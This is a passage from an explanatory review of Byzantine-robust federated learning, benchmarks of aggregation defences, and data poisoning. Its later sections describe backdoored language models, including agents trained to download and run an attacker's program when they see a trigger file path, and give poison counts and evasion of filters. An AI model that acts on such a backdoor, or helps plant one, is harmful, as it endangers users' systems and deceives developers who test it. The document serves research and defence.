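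Karimireddy and colleagues assume that the same workers are Byzantine throughout training. If attackers could change places with honest workers every round, as Xie and colleagues allow, the lower bound would apply to every algorithm, with or without memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, so their defence also depends on some kind of identity check.

The same three researchers proposed bucketing for heterogeneous data in 2022. The server shuffles the gradients, averages them in small groups and applies a robust rule to the group averages, which vary less than the individual gradients. But one attacker contaminates a whole group. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, point out that groups of two can reduce the tolerable share of attackers from a half to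 a quarter. In their MNIST test with 20 workers, the rules they combined with bucketing failed with more than 4 attackers, but withstood at least 6 without it.

### Benchmarks and defences in 2025 and 2026

Designers of most new defences choose their own tests. Zhang and colleagues instead ran 15 attacks against 17 defences under common conditions, with even and uneven data distributions, for a total of 2,040 combinations. They used a small network on MNIST and ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, on CIFAR-10. The table gives the average percentage accuracy of some of the defences against the eight gradient attacks. With no attack, the average accuracy across defences was 95.1% on MNIST and 71.2% on CIFAR-10.

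| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Bucketing (with Krum) | 38.5 | 41.1 |
| Bulyan | 56.4 | 63.0 |
| Krum | 58.4 | 60.2 |
| Plain average, no defence | 62.4 | 57.2 |
| Centred clipping | 66.8 | 61.9 |
| Median | 72.5 | 68.8 |
| DnC | 83.3 | 69.8 |
| FLTrust | 92.0 | 72.0 |

On MNIST, Krum and Bulyan did worse than no defence. DnC, which discards the gradients that stand out most along the direction of greatest variation, did much better, but its accuracy fell sharply when the data were uneven. Only FLTrust kept an average accuracy of about 80 per cent on uneven data.

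Unlike the other rules, FLTrust gives the server a small, clean dataset. The server computes its own gradient from this dataset and weights each worker by how well the worker's gradient agrees with it. The dataset provides the kind of outside information that the impossibility results show is necessary. FLTrust still does not protect honest minorities, because a worker whose gradient points away from the server's gets no weight, so the choice of clean dataset determines which disagreements are treated as honest.

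Averaging over many attacks also makes a defence look stronger than it is, since a real attacker would use whichever attack works best. Wang and colleagues report results for each attack separately. They trained ResNet-20, which has about 270,000 parameters, on moderately uneven CIFAR-10 data with 25 workers. With 4 attackers, the accuracy of clipping fell to 42.2 per cent under the most damaging of six attacks, and with 2 attackers its lowest accuracy was 11.3 per cent, barely better than guessing. This happens because clipping still lets each distant vector pull the result by a constant amount, and these pulls add up when all the attackers pull in the same direction.

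Wang and colleagues' own rule, TQ, gives no weight to vectors beyond the threshold. With 4 attackers, its lowest accuracy was 68.2 per cent, compared with 53.3 per cent for the next best rule, the geometric median. On MNIST with 7 attackers among 20 workers, the lowest accuracy was 91.5 per cent for TQ and 65.0 per cent for the next best rule, an adapted version of Krum. The theory did not predict this gap, because Wang and colleagues prove the same κ for clipping and TQ, about 2.4 when 16 per cent of the workers are Byzantine.

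A scaled-up version of the attack from *Fall of Empires* did the most damage to clipping on CIFAR-10. According to Wang and colleagues, the bucketing paper had tested only vectors a tenth as long as the honest average, which even plain averaging can withstand. Clipping withstood short vectors but failed against long ones, the opposite of Krum's earlier results.

A successful attack refutes the claim that a defence is robust in that setting, but surviving an experiment shows only that the defence withstands the attacks tested. All six attacks tested on TQ predate it, and none was designed around its threshold. TQ behaves like a plain average within that threshold, so an attack adapted to stay inside it would be a more demanding test.

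*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) tested larger groups, with 200 workers training small networks and 10 to 40 per cent of them malicious. Its method, FedLAW, learns a weight for each worker. The server makes a provisional update, collects the workers' losses and gradients at the new point, and adjusts the weights, setting some to zero. This takes two exchanges of messages per step instead of one. When 40 per cent of workers mislabelled their CIFAR-10 data, FedLAW reached 70.5 per cent accuracy, while Bulyan, the best of the other defences, reached 62.2 per cent. When the same share sent reversed gradients and data was very unevenly distributed across workers, FedLAW led by about 3 points, and training with clipping diverged.

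Bulyan came second with 80 attackers among 200 workers, although its guarantee covers at most 49. This is a reason for caution about the test, because the mislabelling was probably far from the worst that 80 attackers could have done.

*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) extends experiments to as many as a million participants, with fewer than a quarter of them Byzantine and no central server. Robust rules normally compare individual updates, which conflicts with keeping those updates private. GISKARD instead approximates the median by counting. Small committees count how many values lie below a trial number, under cryptographic protection and with some added noise, and repeatedly halving the range then locates the median. The busiest participant sends and receives nearly a thousand times less data than under the closest competing method. GISKARD is as robust as the coordinate-wise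 median, so it probably shares the median's weaknesses.

### From small image models to large ones

Even ResNet-18 is thousands of times smaller than a large language model, and several findings suggest that the attacks would be easier on larger models. Under rules such as Krum, the possible error in a single coordinate grows with √d, where d is the number of parameters, although rules that treat each coordinate separately avoid this. Models trained on harder tasks also seem more vulnerable. When Baruch and colleagues shifted every worker's parameters by one standard deviation, accuracy fell from 96.1 to 82.4 per cent on MNIST and from 59.6 to 20.9 per cent on CIFAR-10. They attribute the difference to greater disagreement among workers on the harder task, which gives attackers more room to alter the parameters.

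Gradient noise may also be distributed differently in language tasks than in image tasks. Karimireddy and colleagues write that median-like rules may be good enough for standard image recognition with large samples, where the noise is close to a normal distribution. Language tasks tend to produce gradients with occasional very large values, and the median then differs from the average even if every worker is honest. In one of their examples the average is 1.5 and the median is about 1.26, and adding workers does not close the gap. A robust rule could therefore reduce a language model's accuracy in ways that tests on images would not reveal.

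A company that trains a model in its own data centre can shuffle the data so that all its machines draw from the same pool, and can use very large samples. Both measures reduce the variation among honest workers' gradients, which attackers hide in. But shuffling also spreads any poisoned text across all the machines. Every worker then computes its gradient partly from bad data, so a rule that chooses among workers has no clean majority to choose from.

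## Evidence from data poisoning and systems in use

Companies train most large models on machines they own, so they may rarely face a worker that sends arbitrary gradients. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) raise a similar objection even for federated learning, where Byzantine workers should be most likely. Two of the four authors worked at Google, which uses federated learning to train word prediction in its phone keyboard, Gboard.

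### How realistic the attacks are

Studies of gradient attacks usually assume the attacker controls 20 to 50 per cent of the workers. Gboard has about a billion installations, so a quarter of its workers would be 250 million phones. To send crafted gradients from a phone, an attacker has to break into it and keep control without setting off anti-malware systems. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore consider 0.01 per cent of workers a realistic limit for gradient attacks. They allow 0.1 per cent for data poisoning, which needs no break-in. But even 0.01 per cent of a billion phones is 100,000. At the paper's price of about $25 each, these would cost $2.5 million before the engineers' pay, an amount a government could afford.

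The experiments simulated between 1,000 and 34,000 workers, of which the server picked 25 or 50 in each round. The attacks aimed only to lower overall accuracy. With plain averaging, the percentage accuracy on two of the three datasets was:

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of workers | Gradient attack, 0.01% of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

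On the third dataset, which consists of handwritten characters, gradient attacks reduced accuracy by 10 points according to the paper's introduction, but by about 2 according to its results section. With norm-bounding, the trimmed mean or a variant of Krum, no attack within the realistic limits reduced accuracy by more than about 1 point. Norm-bounding, which clips long updates before averaging, required the least computation and protected about as well as the others. Some better-known rules reduced accuracy even without an attacker. On unevenly distributed CIFAR-10 data, the original Krum reached 46.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 86.6 per cent for averaging.

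The reported accuracy figures overstate how well plain averaging withstands attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues scored each run by the highest accuracy it reached, and a single crafted gradient, if large enough, stops an averaging server from learning anything more. The score therefore reflects how far training got before the server first picked an attacker. With 50 workers per round and 0.01 per cent of them hostile, the server picks one about once in 200 rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that real systems may pick up to 5,000 workers per round, which raises the chance to about 39 per cent in every round. The experiments are good evidence for choosing robust rules that need little computation over those that need more, but poor evidence that a server can do without a robust rule.

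The study also leaves out backdoors, and it assumes that the platform already keeps out fake accounts. That assumption is reasonable for phones, which Google can check for tampering, but less so for recommenders, which learn from accounts. Facebook estimated in 2019 that about 5 per cent of its monthly active accounts were fake, fifty times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues allow for data poisoning. This estimate is a better measure of the problem than the six billion fake accounts Facebook removed that year, because it blocked many of those within minutes of registration.

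### Whether poisoned data can do what crafted gradients do

If a company owns its machines, the theory of Byzantine workers applies only if poisoned data can have the same effect as crafted gradients, which is not obvious. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs the larger of two numbers. Its gradient with respect to either number is always 0 or 1, so no dataset can produce a gradient of 50.

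Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, prove that in one setting such restrictions do not help the defender. The setting is personalized learning, in which each user n has a model $\theta_n$ fitted to that user's data $D_n$, and a shared model ρ stays close to all of them. In the simplest version, training minimizes

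$$\sum_n \mathcal{L}_n(\theta_n, D_n) + \lambda \sum_n \|\rho-\theta_n\|^2 .$$

User n's gradient for the shared model is then $2\lambda(\rho-\theta_n)$. Suppose an attacker sends crafted gradients that settle at some vector g while the shared model settles at the attacker's target ρ\*. An honest user whose own model was ρ\* − g/(2λ) would send the same gradient at that point, so the attacker can pretend to have that model by labeling a large number of examples with its answers. The system then learns the fake model. The attack relies on the guarantee that makes the system attractive to honest users, which is that it learns any user's preferred model once it has enough of that user's data.

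The proof requires convex losses, meaning roughly that the error surface has a single valley. This is true of linear and logistic regression but not of neural networks. The proof also requires the gradient attack to converge, and the amount of poisoned data the attack needs depends on what other users provide. Farhadkhani and colleagues found that replacing the squared distance with a smoothed version of the plain distance prevents arbitrary manipulation, because it limits each user's influence, much as Tournesol's absolute value does.

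*On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same laboratory, compares the best possible guarantees against poisoned data with those against fully Byzantine workers, which can send arbitrary gradients. It assumes neither the personalized setting nor convexity, but it still requires the gradient to be large wherever the loss is well above its minimum. If f of n workers hold poisoned datasets, no gradient-based method can guarantee an error below the order of $(f/n)\,\zeta^2/\mu$, where ζ² measures heterogeneity and μ measures how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. The trimmed mean with local momentum achieves the same order against fully Byzantine workers. In the worst case, then, preparing for arbitrary gradients loses no more accuracy than preparing for poisoned data, up to a constant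 factor.

The 2024 paper also covers a data centre that has shuffled its data, so that b of each worker's m examples are poisoned. The unavoidable error is then of order $(b/m)\,\sigma^2/\mu$, where b/m is the poisoned share of the data and σ² is the variance between the gradients of single examples. The error no longer depends on heterogeneity between workers.

These bounds concern error on the training data. For error on new data, Boudou and colleagues use stability to derive how much more harm crafted gradients can do than poisoned data. Stability measures how much the loss on any example can change when one honest training example is replaced. Suppose f of n workers are hostile, the loss is convex, and the server averages the n − f gradients that vary least. Poisoning then increases that change by order f/(n − f), while Byzantine workers increase it by at least order √(f/(n − 2f)) once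 they make up a third of the total. Without constants, these expressions equal 0.67 for poisoning and 1.41 for Byzantine workers when 40 of 100 workers are hostile, and 0.96 and 4.95 when 49 are.

The proof relies on Byzantine workers sending values larger than any data could produce, and on their watching training and changing their behaviour when a single honest example changes. A poisoner can do neither, and has to fix the dataset in advance. Boudou and colleagues have no strong lower bound when the malicious share is below a third, so nobody has proved the gap for the tiny shares that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic.

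Plain averaging can outperform robust rules when the attacker is weaker. In label poisoning, the attacker changes only the labels, for instance by marking spam as harmless. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, prove that plain averaging then has a smaller error bound than the leading robust rules, provided the honest workers' data differ enough. Suppose five honest workers send +1 and four send −1. A poisoned worker, limited to the same range because it can only change labels, also sends +1. The honest average is 0.11. Averaging all ten values gives 0.2, while the median gives 1. In general, if a poisoned gradient can lie at most a distance A from the honest average, f poisoned workers out of n shift the plain average by no more than fA/n, whereas a robust rule's error grows as the honest workers' data become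 more different.

The four results are compatible because they assume different limits on the attacker. Farhadkhani and colleagues' 2024 lower bound assumes that poisoned datasets can push gradients without limit, in which case the server needs a robust rule. Peng and colleagues limit the push, and averaging then does better if the disagreement among honest participants is large compared with it. An attacker who posts text on the web has more freedom than label poisoning assumes, because they choose every word of a document, but less than the Byzantine model assumes, because they cannot see the gradients or react to them.

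### Poisoned language models

All of these theorems concern an average error, which an attacker does not need to raise to plant a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and proportionally more text for larger models. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

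For the largest models, 250 documents were 0.00016 per cent of the training text, so they would barely change an error bound proportional to the poisoned share. Adding honest data did not help in these experiments, although the theory implies that it should dilute an attack. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which offsets the extra clean text. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage that adapts a trained model with a smaller dataset, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

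The overall quality of a model does depend on the share of its training text that is corrupted. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction ε of the training text at random, using larger fractions than backdoor studies do, and measured how much worse the models predicted clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, followed $C\varepsilon^a$, where a was not a whole number and varied with model size and training progress. If the loss depended smoothly on ε, the damage would grow as ε², because the clean model sits at a minimum of the loss, where a displacement proportional to ε raises the loss only in proportion to ε².

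Halder and colleagues base their explanation on rare but informative examples. In a simple model that they solve exactly, a clipping threshold high enough to preserve the influence of these examples also increases the influence of poisoned ones, and the best compromise gives an exponent below 2. The conflict between honest minorities and attackers recurs here between kinds of text. Applying the explanation to language models requires a further assumption about the shape of their error surface, which the paper supports with numerical evidence but does not prove.

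A backdoor that produces gibberish is only a nuisance, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models on 100 billion tokens (word fragments), of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer's command line. The backdoor made the agent issue a command to download and run an attacker's program. The table gives the percentage of test requests on which the agent issued such a command in at least one of 32 attempts, for two kinds of trigger.

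| Parameters | Ordinary-looking file path | Rare string of characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command. They also scored as well as clean models on ordinary tests, so a developer who checked only general ability would not have noticed the backdoor.

However, these experiments used much more poison than the gibberish experiments, roughly 500,000 documents at the 0.1 per cent rate. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string worked on only 1.4 per cent of requests. A few hundred documents can plant a simple backdoor, but nobody has shown that so few can plant a harmful action that survives later training. The trend with model size is worrying, though the largest model tested is still small by current standards.

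Later training does remove some backdoors. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoned fine-tuning taught models of up to 8 billion parameters to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, then deactivated the backdoor. Hu and colleagues used preferences from the same public dataset, but their largest model's success rate with the file path fell only from 92.0 to 91.3 per cent. One likely reason is that the preference data concern harmful requests, so they bear directly on the first backdoor but have little to do with commands on a computer. The two backdoors also entered at different stages of training, so the comparison does not establish the cause.

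An outsider could plausibly get enough poisoned text into a training corpus. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, an open training dataset. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Victoria Graf and others in which poisoned content got through realistic web-crawling pipelines. But in all the experiments above, the researchers did the poisoning themselves, so the results don't measure how often real attackers try.

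### Training over the internet

Some developers now train language models on computers belonging to strangers, which is much closer to the setting of the original theorems. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. Outside contributors' machines generated the answers the model learned from, while trusted machines computed the updates. A method called TOPLOC checked the contributors' work by comparing a compact record of the model's internal activations with recomputed values. Templar, another 2025 project, trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model using updates from anyone who joined. Its scoring system, Gauntlet, estimated how much each update reduced the model's loss and rewarded contributors accordingly.

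Both projects relied mainly on checking individual contributions, whereas a median or Krum relies on an honest majority. They could check contributions because the organizers knew what each machine was supposed to compute. Checking also avoids most of the repeated work that replication requires, as long as a check takes much less computation than the original task. It doesn't work for phones or hospitals, because their data are private and the server can't recompute the results without them. It also wouldn't catch poisoned text that the organizers themselves had handed out, since a machine that processes such text correctly passes the check.

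### The impossibility argument and the call for a pause

In *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that securing large models will always make them significantly less accurate. The most accurate models need an enormous number of parameters and text from varied users, some of them fake. Robust averaging fails under these conditions. The survey makes a similar argument about privacy. If honest vectors have lengths of around √d, where d is the number of parameters, a method that hides each person's contribution has an error of about d²/N² for N people, ignoring logarithmic factors. Accuracy would then require far more people than parameters.

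The poisoning theorem concerns only the estimation of averages. To extend it to language models, El-Mhamdi and colleagues reason that an algorithm able to learn anything securely could also estimate averages securely. The theorem shows that secure estimation is impossible, so such an algorithm is impossible too. But a developer does not need an algorithm that can learn anything, and language modelling may be one of the easier cases. The survey cautiously describes secure training as "unlikely to be easier" than estimating an average.

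The conflict with accuracy is also an inference, because the theorem does not address how well a model performs. It is inferred from the observation that larger models trained on more user-generated text have performed better, a trend that better data or training methods could change.

The experiments of 2025 and 2026 support the survey's warning better than its theorem does. Large models are easy to poison, and larger ones sometimes more so, but the attacks succeed without moving any average very far, so remedies have to address that. Filtering is the obvious remedy, but Hu and colleagues explain that it is hard because so little poison is enough that a filter must catch nearly all of it, and their most effective poisoned documents read like ordinary prose. A filter that removes 99 per cent of poisoned documents raises the number an attacker must post from 250 to 25,000, which a language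 model can write cheaply. El-Mhamdi also co-wrote a study, led by Wassim Bouaziz, in which models learned a secret response to a prompt that never appeared in their training data, so searching the data for the trigger would have found nothing.

Knowing where the data came from is more promising, and the two camps agree on this. Hu and colleagues want developers to treat the origin of training text as part of a model's security. El-Mhamdi and colleagues want reliable ways to certify data providers, ideally with one verifiable digital identity per person. Certification makes it harder for one attacker to pose as thousands of people, but Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) point out that real people with verified identities also have reasons to mislead an algorithm. Certification also does little against an attack that needs as few as 250 documents, because one certified person could write them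 all.

The survey says that later fine-tuning seems to reduce harm but guarantees little, and the mixed results on backdoors support this. It gives much less attention to defences that operate after training, which Hu and colleagues consider more practical than cleaning the data. A developer can run an agent in an isolated environment, give it few permissions and require a person to confirm risky commands. These measures work whatever the trigger is, because the agent must eventually issue the harmful command. They suit actions that a monitor can recognize, and would do less against a recommender that slightly favours one side of an argument.

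El-Mhamdi and colleagues end by calling for a moratorium on the large-scale deployment and commercialization of large AI models, and of any high-dimensional model trained mostly on varied user-generated data. They also ask regulators to presume that such models break the law until their developers demonstrate otherwise, as regulators do with aircraft and medicines. The theorems alone do not justify the moratorium, because they do not quantify the harm an unavoidable error would cause or the benefits a pause would forgo. The demand for certification is easier to support, because it requires only that developers cannot currently rule out a backdoor by testing. Hu and colleagues provide direct evidence of this, since their backdoored agents did as well as clean agents on ordinary tests.
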